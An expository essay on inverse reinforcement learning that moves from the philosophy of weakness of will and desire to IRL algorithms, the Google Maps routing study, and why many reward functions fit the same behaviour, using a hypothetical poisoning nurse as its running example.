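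An observer who calls akrasia a fault in the planner has to assume that the agent's considered judgement expresses her real objective. Some philosophers doubt that it does. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Alison McIntyre argues that someone like Huck may be doing what he has most reason to do, since he gave weight to Miss Watson's property rights and ignored his affection for Jim when he formed his judgement. Nomy Arpaly similarly holds that a person's best judgement is just another belief, which may fit badly with the rest of what she believes and wants.

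Traditionalists reply that Huck still reasons badly, even if things turn out well, because he ignores his own conclusion. But an observer trying to infer Huck's goals has to take either his judgement or friendship as his objective. If she chooses his judgement, she will treat his loyalty as a planning error and expect him to turn Jim in once he corrects it. If she chooses friendship, she will conclude that his planner worked and his opinion about his duty was wrong. She will then expect him to stay loyal, which seems the better forecast.

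### Wanting what one thinks is bad

So far the akratic person has wanted something pleasant, and even Leontius presumably saw something attractive in looking. Many philosophers have held that to want anything is to see it as good in some way, a thesis called the guise of the good. If it is true, the nurse who wants her patient dead must see something good in the death, and Socrates can ask whether she is mistaken about that.

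Michael Stocker attacked the thesis in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He argued that a person's "mood, energy, and interest" affect whether he is moved by what he values. Someone in despair may see plenty of good that he could do and have no desire to do any of it. This counts against Davidson's second principle, because it shows that people can judge something better without wanting it more. It does not refute the guise of the good, which is only the claim that a person who wants something must see good in it. To refute that claim, Stocker needs examples of people who want things they see as bad, such as an angry man who wants to hurt someone.

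David Velleman argued in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) that desiring something means treating it as something to be brought about, which is different from treating it as good. A person in a self-destructive mood may want something because it is harmful. Velleman also thought that philosophers had made Milton's Satan too good. Elizabeth Anscombe had suggested that Satan makes evil his good only because he values his liberty, which would mean that he is still pursuing something good.

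Defenders of the thesis can reply that a man who smashes his own plates in despair must at least see some relief in it. Sometimes he does, but he may feel relieved because he has done what he wanted, and then the relief cannot explain why he wanted to do it. This objection makes the thesis doubtful, although it's hard to prove that a person saw no good in what he did.

### Hume's separation of belief and desire

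In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume rejects the idea of a contest between reason and passion. Mattey's commentary on the section traces that idea back at least to Book IV of the *Republic*. Hume argues that reason can discover only how ideas are related and what causes what. Learning the cause of an effect will not move someone who doesn't care about the effect. Reason can therefore direct a desire towards the means of satisfying it, but cannot by itself create or oppose a desire.

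Hume argues that passions, by which he means desires and emotions, cannot be true or false because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent the world. Anger, he says, no more represents something than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. He allows that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve his end, but even then the mistake is in the belief. Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good.

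Hume would say that Sam has a calm desire to be fresh in the morning and a more violent one for wine, and that the violent desire is stronger tonight. In his view, people mistake calm desires for reason because they barely feel them, and strength of mind is a tendency for the calm desires to win. Sam would then be weak but would have made no error of reasoning.

The effect on Socrates' argument is larger. Hume observes that he may want a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but he stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it is not. A nurse who gives poison in the belief that it is medicine would likewise stop wanting to give it if she learned what it was. More surprisingly, a nurse who kills for an inheritance would also stop wanting the patient dead if she learned that the patient had cut her out of the will, because she wants the death only as a means. But Hume also describes a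 resentment that makes him want his enemy's suffering "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself". If he is right, a fully informed agent can aim at harm. A nurse who feels this resentment towards her patient may know everything about the powder, the patient and the consequences for herself, and still want the patient dead.

Socrates would answer that this nurse has the false evaluative belief that revenge is worth having. If he counts every bad objective as a false belief about what is good, then all wrongdoing comes from ignorance by definition. But neither his classification nor Hume's shows whether the nurse would stop if someone corrected her. To learn that, someone would have to find out whether her wish for revenge depends on an opinion that she could lose.

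### What a reward function leaves out

A reward function does not show which of these accounts is true. Suppose a nurse's reward function gives 4.5 to her patient's death and 0 to the patient's survival. She might hate the patient, with 4.5 measuring how much she wants the death. Or she might want to do what is really good but be unsure what that is. Say she is 95 per cent confident that the death would be just, which she values at 10, and 5 per cent confident that it would be a terrible wrong, which she values at −100. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, which is also 4.5.

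As long as neither nurse learns anything new about right and wrong, the two will plan the same murder and take the same risks to carry it out. Suppose a friend argues with them, and the second nurse's confidence that the death would be just falls to 90 per cent. The average becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so she puts the poison back. The first nurse may agree completely with the same argument and still go ahead.

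## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward function?

Researchers who use IRL try to recover only the value the nurse places on her patient's death, 4.5, and not her reasons for it. They usually assume that the agent has true beliefs and plans well or nearly so, and that they know its discount factor, so only the reward function is left to find. Many reward functions will still fit the behaviour, so each method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

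### From shopping to bus engines

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers' preferences through their purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. If she is consistent, she will never buy the second when she could buy the first instead. However, Samuelson's shopper does not have to think about how today's purchase affects tomorrow's options.

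In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman studied choices that have later consequences. Engineers normally decide what a control system should minimise, such as an aircraft's deviation from its course, and then work out the best rule for minimising it. Kalman started with a rule and asked what, if anything, it would be the best rule for minimising. Rawat and Rust trace inverse optimal control, a tradition in control theory, to his paper.

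In 1987, John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who looked after the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each engine. A new engine was expensive, but an old one might break down. Rust used the mileage records and Zurcher's decisions to infer how Zurcher weighed the expense against the risk. Zurcher sometimes replaced one engine and kept another with similar mileage, which Rust explained by supposing that Zurcher knew things about the buses that weren't in the records.

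Stuart Russell posed the problem to computer scientists in 1998 and called it inverse reinforcement learning. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They hoped to explain how people and animals behave and to give machines a reward function to pursue.

### Rewards that make the observed policy best

In the simplest case that Ng and Russell consider, the observer knows the whole policy, there are finitely many states, and the reward depends only on the state. They relabel the actions so that the agent's choice in every state has the name a₁. Write R for the column of rewards, V for the column of values, and P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action *a*, with one row for each state. The condition for "always a₁" to be the best policy then takes five steps:

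1. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads, so V = R + γP_a₁V.
2. Rearranging gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged.
3. The policy is optimal if a₁ does at least as well as every other action *a* in every state, that is, if R + γP_a₁V ≥ R + γP_aV.
4. The agent receives R in its present state whatever it does next, so R cancels. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same point by this route, which leaves P_a₁V ≥ P_aV.
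5. Substituting for V gives (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action *a*.

In words, the states that a₁ leads to must be worth at least as much, on average, as the states that any other action leads to. A reward function fits the behaviour if and only if it meets this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always meets it, because it makes all actions equally good.

Ng and Russell therefore add preferences for some reward functions over others. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes two. The first is for the reward function under which the observed action beats the next best one by the largest margin, with a cap on the size of rewards so that the margin cannot grow without limit. The second is a penalty on the total size of the rewards, which favours functions that reward only a few states. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity within fixed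 limits, then quickly finds the function that best satisfies both.

Suppose that a dog can choose at each step to be in the kitchen, the hall or the bedroom, and always chooses the kitchen. Ng and Russell's condition requires only that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the other two. Let rewards run from −1 to 1, and add up the margins over the three rooms. If the penalty is 1 for each unit of reward, positive or negative, the programme gives the kitchen 1 and the other rooms −1, implying that the dog likes the kitchen and dislikes the other rooms. If the penalty is 2, the kitchen gets 1 and the other rooms get 0. If it is 4, every room gets 0, implying that the dog has no preferences. The dog behaves the same way in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the observer's choice of penalty. Ng and Russell call their preferences for large margins and small rewards "natural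 heuristics", which seems fair.

### Copying the expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine to drive as a person does. They could drive competently, but did not think they could write down a reward function for driving well. Instead, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of known features of the situation, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car.

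For any policy, they add up how much of each feature the driver can expect over time, with later moments discounted. If μ is the list of these totals and *w* the list of weights, the value of the policy is *w* · μ, each total multiplied by its weight and summed. So two policies with the same totals have the same value, whatever the weights are. A machine that matches the expert's totals will do as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if nobody ever learns what those standards were. The algorithm works as follows:

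1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is very small, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies nearly matches the expert's totals. The algorithm again chooses the weights that give the largest margin, but here only as a means of finding better policies. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward function. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise describes the aim of IRL as finding a reward function that leads to similar behaviour when a learner maximises it. This is a more modest aim than finding out what the demonstrator wanted. The guarantee also depends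 on the list of features. If the expert cares about something not on the list, such as a passenger's comfort, the machine may do worse by a corresponding amount.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated car. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the algorithm learned to copy each one recognisably. In one style he drove off the road on the right and swerved back to hit cars in the right-hand lane. In another he stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, crashing into whatever was in front of him. Collisions had the same feature total in both demonstrations, 0.06, but the inferred weight on collisions was about 0.108 when he was trying to crash and 0.009 when he was ignoring the traffic. Collisions alone could not distinguish the two styles, but the rest of the driving indicated the difference. This evidence is encouraging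 but slight, because the styles were exaggerated and, as Abbeel and Ng say, their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

### Agents who do not always choose the best action

Both of these methods have trouble with a commuter who usually takes one route but sometimes takes another. If she always takes a best action, the two routes must be equal in value, which leaves her preference for one unexplained. Rawat and Rust report a similar criticism from Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who argued that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives, when real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor.

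Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use probabilities instead. They keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the feature totals match, and of all the ways of behaving that meet it, they choose the most random. They do this because any less random choice would build in a pattern that the data do not require. They measure randomness by entropy, which is −Σ p log p, summed over the possibilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33.

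When each action has only one possible result, the probability of a path in this model is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If a commuter's three routes take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and each minute reduces her reward by 1 unit, she will take them on about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of days. The agent is therefore noisily rational, which means it chooses better routes more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best.

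To find the weights, the observer starts with a guess, computes the feature totals it predicts and compares them with the real ones. If commuters use motorways more than the guess predicts, he raises the weight on motorways, and he keeps adjusting the weights until the totals agree. Rawat and Rust show that the same weights also make the observed choices as probable as possible, so maximum likelihood can find them without using the concept of entropy. The method picks out a single policy, but the result still depends on which features the observer chose to list.

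When outcomes depend partly on chance, the original entropy measure counts the randomness in those outcomes as well as in the agent's choices. According to Rawat and Rust, this biases the model towards risky actions. Ziebart and colleagues corrected the problem in 2010 with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

### Starting from a prior

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, assigns a probability to each reward function instead of choosing a single one. The observer begins with a prior, which is a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour. The observer multiplies each prior probability by the probability that an agent with that reward function would have acted as observed, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. These final probabilities show how confident the observer should be in each reward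 function. An observer who needs one answer can take the most probable reward function and still see how probable the others are.

Suppose an observer thinks one nurse in a thousand wants her patient dead. He assumes that such a nurse would give poison on 90 per cent of occasions, and that a nurse who wants her patient to live would do so by mistake on 1 per cent. After one dose of poison, the probability that this nurse wants the patient dead rises to about 8 per cent. After a second, it is 89 per cent. An observer who started at one in ten thousand would reach only 45 per cent after the second dose. Both calculations assume that the nurse knows what she is giving. If someone has swapped the labels on the jars, each dose of poison will make both observers more confident that a well-meaning nurse wants her patient dead.

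The prior plays the same role as the penalty in Ng and Russell's programme, but it makes the assumption explicit. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the largest-margin reward function is the most probable one under a prior that makes most rewards likely to be close to zero. So an observer who prefers simple reward functions is assuming something about what agents tend to want, whether or not he thinks of it that way.

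Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy IRL both describe a noisy agent, but they can lead to different conclusions from the same choices because they assume different planners. Suppose a left turn leads to one route, a right turn leads to a road that soon divides into two, and all three routes are equally good. The agent in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL compares the best route on each side, so it turns left half the time. The maximum entropy agent is equally likely to take each whole route, so it turns left a third of the time. If half of all drivers turn left, an observer using Bayesian IRL will conclude that the routes are equally good, while one using maximum entropy IRL will conclude that drivers prefer the left route.

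### Three explanations for one formula

Economists reached the maximum entropy formula from a different starting point. In the model that Rust developed for Zurcher's engines, the agent never makes an error. Each action carries an extra reward, a taste shock, that the agent knows about and the observer does not, and the agent always takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the choices look random to the observer and have these probabilities:

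π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ), where the sum runs over every available action a′

Computer scientists call this formula softmax, and economists call it multinomial logit. σ sets the amount of noise, and the closer it is to zero, the more reliably the agent takes the best action. The entropy version has no hidden shocks, but the agent receives a bonus for varying its behaviour, equal to σ times the entropy of its choices. Rawat and Rust show that both versions lead to the same values for Q and the same probabilities, so no record of states and actions could distinguish between them.

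The agent in the earlier example could take a gamble worth 6.5 or a sure payment worth 5. With σ at 1, softmax predicts that it will gamble about 82 per cent of the time. An economist would say that when it took the sure payment, it chose correctly for a reason the observer could not see, such as a bill due that day. On the entropy account, it took the lesser option because it values variety. Ramachandran and Amir's model gives the same 82 per cent here but treats the sure payment as a mistake. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They point to a fourth account, by Matějka and McKay, in which people choose imperfectly because learning about their options takes effort.

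Which account is true may not matter for forecasting, but it would matter to a hospital. If a nurse reaches for the poison once in a thousand times, the economists' model implies that she preferred it on that occasion, while the Bayesian model implies that she slipped.

### Route advice from 110 million trips

Google has used IRL on a very large scale to recommend routes. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, divided the world's roads into about 200 million states and trained on 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. Their reward function used a small neural network to score each stretch of road on features such as travel time, distance and surface, and added a separate adjustment for each stretch. These adjustments accounted for nearly all of its 360 million parameters.

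Barnes and colleagues counted a route as correct only if it exactly matched the traveller's, and compared their system with one that took the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. For driving, exact matches worldwide rose from about 43 to about 50 per cent of trips, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. The gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1 per cent, but there was no worldwide data for them, so this figure appears to come from the nine test cities. These results are narrower than the 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality around the world that Rawat and Rust cite. Some travellers were presumably following the app's own suggestions, so a match does not prove that they liked the route best. Even so, seven percentage points is a substantial improvement over a hand-tuned system.

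The choice of rule made little difference to the predictions. With the largest reward function, Bayesian IRL matched 49.9 per cent of drives in the nine cities, maximum entropy 50.1 per cent and a margin method 46.8 per cent. A compromise did best, at 50.3 per cent. In it, the simulated driver chooses noisily among all routes for the next few stretches of road and assumes the single best route after that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that real drivers may plan in a similar way. The size of the reward function mattered more, since a simple weighted sum of features did not exceed 46 per cent under any rule.

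Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions can produce the same trips, and that theirs will include some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want. This does little harm while the system recommends routes on the roads where it was trained. The separate adjustments would be useless in a new city, because each belongs to one stretch of road. Some also correct mistakes in the map. In Spokane, the map marked a road as open when posts blocked it, and the system learned a large negative reward for that stretch, as though drivers disliked it. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers went through it, so the system learned a large positive reward for the gate.

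## Why do many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

A perfect map would have corrected Google's mistake about the blocked road in Spokane, but many reward functions would still have fitted the trips. Many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour even when the observer knows everything else about the agent, including what it believes, how it plans, how heavily it discounts the future and how often it takes each action in each state.

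### Changes that leave the best policy alone

In the simplest case, a reward function has the same value everywhere, such as zero, which makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, exclude this case by assuming that an agent sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. Under that assumption, a nurse who always reaches for the same jar can't be indifferent between the jars.

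Adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change the agent's behaviour either. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to each reward raises the value of every action by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. But behaviour can change if the agent can decide when the rewards stop. Suppose a commuter loses 1 for every minute on the road, and the rewards stop when she gets home. She will hurry. If we add 2 to each reward, she gains 1 a minute and never goes home. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, therefore treats such additions as harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled.

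Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which action is best. If we double the rewards in the earlier example, the gamble is worth 13 and the sure payment 10, so a perfect planner still gambles. A noisily rational agent would gamble 95 per cent of the time instead of 82, because the gap has doubled while the noise, σ, has stayed at 1. But if σ doubles too, the agent again gambles 82 per cent of the time. So an observer who doesn't know σ cannot tell whether the agent has strong desires and chooses noisily, or has weaker desires and chooses more consistently.

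Potential shaping moves credit between the present and the future. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it because engineers often add rewards to guide a machine that learns by trial and error, and these can backfire. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on their work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

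Klassen illustrates the problem with a line of positions leading to a goal, where each step costs 1. A bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back still costs 1. The agent gains 1 from each pair of steps and can repeat them for ever. Ng and colleagues' solution is to give every state a number, its potential Φ(s), and to add this amount to the reward for going from s to s′:

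γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each position and there is no discounting, a step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained. The two steps then give a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus. Along any path, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted one step later. In the long run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the bonus changes the total reward of every option by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

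The same result makes it hard for an observer to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Suppose one nurse gets a reward of 10 when her patient dies. Another gets 9 for giving the poison and nothing for the death, but would lose 10 if she then gave the antidote. With a discount factor of 0.9, these reward functions differ only by a potential of 10 in the state where the patient has taken the poison and is still alive. The first nurse wants a death and the second enjoys poisoning people, but both will poison the patient and withhold the antidote, and if they are noisily rational, they will hesitate equally often.

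Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward function is guaranteed to preserve the optimal behaviour unless the engineer knows more about the environment. An observer usually watches an agent in one environment, where other changes may also preserve that behaviour, so even more reward functions can fit it.

### One free number for every state

A perfect planner shows which action is best but not by how much. A noisily rational agent reveals more, because how often it takes each action depends on the size of the gap. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what an observer of such an agent still cannot learn. Their Theorem 1 concerns an agent that follows the softmax formula because it receives an entropy bonus. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function produces that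 policy and makes each state worth v(s) to the agent, counting the bonus:

R(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s), where the sum runs over every next state s′

Steps 1 and 2 of the proof show that every reward function that produces the policy has this form. Steps 3 to 5 show the converse, that every choice of v gives a reward function that produces the policy.

1. In this model a state's value is V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), summed over the actions. The softmax formula then becomes π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ).
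2. Taking logarithms gives σ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing Q as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives the formula in the theorem with V in place of v.
3. Now choose any v and compute R from the formula. An agent with this reward has some value function V. Let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/σ measure how far V is from v. Substituting R into step 1 gives exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)).
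4. The right-hand side is an average, and it cannot exceed exp(γ × the largest g). In the state where g is largest, the largest g is therefore no more than γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the largest g cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest g cannot be negative.
5. So g is zero everywhere and V equals v. Putting R and v back into step 1 returns the policy π.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a simpler reason for the ambiguity. The policy depends only on the differences between the values of the actions in a state, so raising them all equally doesn't change the policy. An observer can learn which actions are better in a state, and by how much, but not how good it is to be in that state.

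Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function has *n* × *k* unknown numbers. The policy gives only *n* × (*k* − 1) equations, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so *n* numbers remain free, one for each state. With three states and two actions, the observer has three equations for six unknowns. With ten actions, there are 27 equations for 30 unknowns, which still leaves three numbers free.

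Setting v to zero everywhere leaves R = σ log π, so in each state the agent gets more reward from the actions it is more likely to take. All states are worth the same to this agent, so it has no reason to plan ahead. A student who spends three years training as a nurse may want the career, but a reward function on which she just enjoys each lecture and exam for its own sake will fit her behaviour equally well. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume agents are short-sighted in this way.

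The theorem also means that a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent was pursuing anything. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen has a reward function that fits it, and that this reward need not be the agent's own if the agent does not plan as the model assumes. An observer could fit a reward function perfectly to a person who chose every action by rolling dice.

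Economists have their own version of the result, which Kang (2026) credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond short lists of states to much more general sets of states and actions. An observer can still recover the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to events that never happen.

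### Two agents and a broken action

The free numbers matter when the environment changes. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "move" takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5, σ is 1, and in both states the observer sees the agent choose each action half the time.

An agent with v = 0 in both states, which we call the indifferent agent, has a reward of log 0.5, or −0.693, for every action. A second agent, which we call the fussy agent, has v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 2. The formula gives it a reward of −0.693 − 0.5 × 2 + 0 = −1.693 for moving from A to B, and −0.693 − 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 0.307 for staying in B.

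| State and action | Indifferent agent's reward | Fussy agent's reward | Fussy agent's choices after "move" breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 | 73.1% |
| A, move | −0.693 | −1.693 | 26.9% |
| B, stay | −0.693 | 0.307 | 26.9% |
| B, move | −0.693 | 1.307 | 73.1% |

The fussy agent gets 1 less reward for moving from A than for staying. But being in B is worth 2 more to it than being in A, and half of that difference exactly offsets the lower reward for moving. In B, it gets 1 more for moving than for staying, but loses the same amount by ending up in A. It therefore chooses evenly between moving and staying, as the indifferent agent does.

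Then "move" stops working, and both actions leave the agent where it is. The indifferent agent still chooses evenly. The fussy agent still incurs a penalty for choosing "move" in A but gets nothing in return, so it picks "stay" there with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731. In B it picks "move" with the same probability, because it can now collect the extra reward without leaving. An observer who had attributed either agent's reward function to the other would have predicted the choice probabilities correctly until "move" stopped working.

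This result assumes that the fussy agent dislikes choosing "move" even when it goes nowhere, because the formula attaches each reward to a state and an action. If the agent dislikes only the journey from A to B, a failed move brings no extra penalty, and after the breakdown the agent will choose evenly too. The observer can't tell from the earlier record which of these the agent dislikes, because every attempt to move succeeded.

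### The same doses for opposite reasons

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on an action's outcome as well as on the state and the action. This seems realistic, since a nurse presumably cares whether the patient recovers and not only which medicine she gives. But it adds another ambiguity, which they call S′-redistribution. When an action can have several outcomes, raising the reward for one and lowering it for another leaves the behaviour unchanged as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

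Suppose a drug cures half the patients who take it and kills the rest, and a nurse decides once for each patient whether to give it. One nurse values a cure at 10 and a death at 0, and another values them the other way round. Both value leaving the patient as he is at 3. Giving the drug has an expected value of 5 for each nurse, so with σ at 1 each gives it 88 per cent of the time. Neither has a false belief about the drug, and they plan in the same way, so even a very long record of their choices would not show which of them is trying to kill patients.

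An improved version of the drug cures 90 per cent of patients. It is worth 9 to the nurse who wants cures, and she gives it almost every time. It is worth only 1 to the nurse who wants deaths, and she gives it 12 per cent of the time. Two nurses with opposite goals could also have behaved alike if the original drug had cured 80 per cent of patients instead of half. A nurse who valued a death at 40 and a cure at 0 would have matched one who valued a cure at 10 and a death at 0, because the drug would have been worth 8 on average to each. The example assumes that the ward offers no surer way to kill a patient, because a nurse who wanted deaths would presumably use it.

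Skalse and colleagues prove a general result about changes in the environment that alter the probabilities of an action's outcomes. For any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof uses two equations, one that keeps the action's average reward unchanged under the old probabilities and one that sets it to the chosen value under the new ones. Both can hold at once because the probabilities differ. The old behaviour therefore guarantees nothing about behaviour in the new environment unless the observer makes other assumptions about the reward.

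One such assumption is that rewards never depend on outcomes. This rules out redistribution, but the remaining ambiguity is enough to make a forecast wrong, as the example of the fussy agent shows.

Potential shaping seems much less troubling than redistribution for anyone trying to identify bad objectives, because redistribution can make a murderer look exactly like a good nurse. With potential shaping, the nurse who wants a death and the nurse who enjoys poisoning are both dangerous. If their rewards attach to outcomes, they will still behave alike when the medicines change, as long as they discount the future as before.

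### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues propose judging a source of data by what the observer wants to do with the reward function. The data are good enough for a particular use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also serve that use equally well, for example by leading to the same best policy.

A perfect planner's policy is among the least informative sources of evidence about its rewards. The observer can assign any value to each state, then choose any rewards under which the agent's preferred actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less, by any amount. If the observer sees only where the agent goes, rewards in places it never visits are almost unrestricted, as long as they don't give it a reason to go there. A noisy policy also reveals how much worse the other actions are, so the rewards that fit it differ only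 by potential shaping and redistribution.

Researchers also learn rewards by showing a person two examples of behaviour and asking which is better. Skalse and colleagues find that a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Suppose a judge who is never wrong ranks a cure above continued illness and illness above death. If a cure is worth 10 and death 0, illness could be worth 3, which would make a drug that is equally likely to cure or kill a good bet, or 6, which would make it a bad one. The ranking is the same either way. A judge whose errors follow the softmax formula would prefer illness to death 95 per cent of the time if illness were worth 3, and 99.8 per cent if it were worth 6, so researchers could infer the value of illness from the error rate. However, this requires very many comparisons and errors that follow the formula closely, and Skalse and colleagues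 acknowledge that people's errors rarely do.

If the judge compares only complete histories from the starting state onwards, the observer cannot rule out some potential shaping. The nurse who wants a death and the nurse who enjoys poisoning both assign a total reward of 9 to the history in which the patient takes poison and dies, so these comparisons could not distinguish them. Comparing fragments of histories could distinguish them. If each nurse honestly compared giving the poison, ignoring whatever follows, with doing nothing, the nurse who wants a death would be indifferent and the nurse who enjoys poisoning would nearly always choose the poison. With noisy comparisons of every possible fragment, the observer can recover the reward for everything that can happen.

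Almost all of these sources are good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment. The exception is rankings from a judge who never errs, which may not show which gambles are worth taking. Copying an expert doesn't require knowing the expert's true preferences either, but understanding the expert does, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. So does forecasting the effects of a new policy, which Rawat and Rust describe as economists' main aim. The ambiguity is therefore a bigger problem for economists than for researchers who only want to train machines from demonstrations.

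Some researchers respond by choosing one of the reward functions that fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a least-squares rule. The rule gives everyone the same target to estimate but, like the penalty in the example of the dog, adds no information about the agent. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that leads a player to roughly the same best responses as the true one, and finds that even this can be impossible when the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies. To recover more of the reward itself, an observer needs different evidence, such as the same agent's behaviour in other surroundings.

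A hospital pharmacist deciding how much of the evenly balanced drug to order can use either nurse's reward function, because both nurses give that drug 88 per cent of the time. If he is about to replace it with the improved version, he needs to know which nurse is on duty.

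## Which further observations narrow the reward function down?

The pharmacist could find out which nurse is on duty by introducing the improved drug and watching how often the nurse gives it, although no hospital would run that trial. Several researchers have worked out which changes to an agent's surroundings an observer needs to see, and how many, to narrow down its reward function.

### Choosing the environments

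Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an experimenter who can put the same agent into one environment after another. An environment here is everything in the MDP except the reward function. They assume that the agent plans perfectly and that its reward depends only on the state it is in.

Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability concerns reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it does no harm. Amin and Singh prove that, on their assumptions, two reward functions are equivalent only if they differ in scale, by a constant, or both. The proof excludes agents that value every state equally, because they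 can behave in any way. Amin and Singh call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, and the right experiments will remove it.

An experimenter with complete control over the environment can proceed as follows:

1. Put the states into pairs. In each pair, let one action keep the agent where it is and the other take it to its partner. The choice shows which state the agent prefers. Pair up the winners and repeat until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
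2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying for ever and taking a gamble, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
3. If the agent takes the gamble, raise α. If it refuses, lower α. Halve the remaining range each time.

Suppose a nurse values a cured patient at 10, an ill one at 3 and a dead one at 0. She would accept a 50 per cent risk of death for a chance of a cure, because that gamble is worth 5. She would refuse a 75 per cent risk, which lowers the gamble's value to 2.5, but accept a 62.5 per cent risk. Her answers converge on 70 per cent, where the gamble is worth 3, the same as illness. Her value for illness is therefore three tenths of the way from death to cure. If she wanted patients to die, her answers in the first step would already have shown it.

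The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states and a permitted error of 1 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, about 20 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six for the rounds of gambles.
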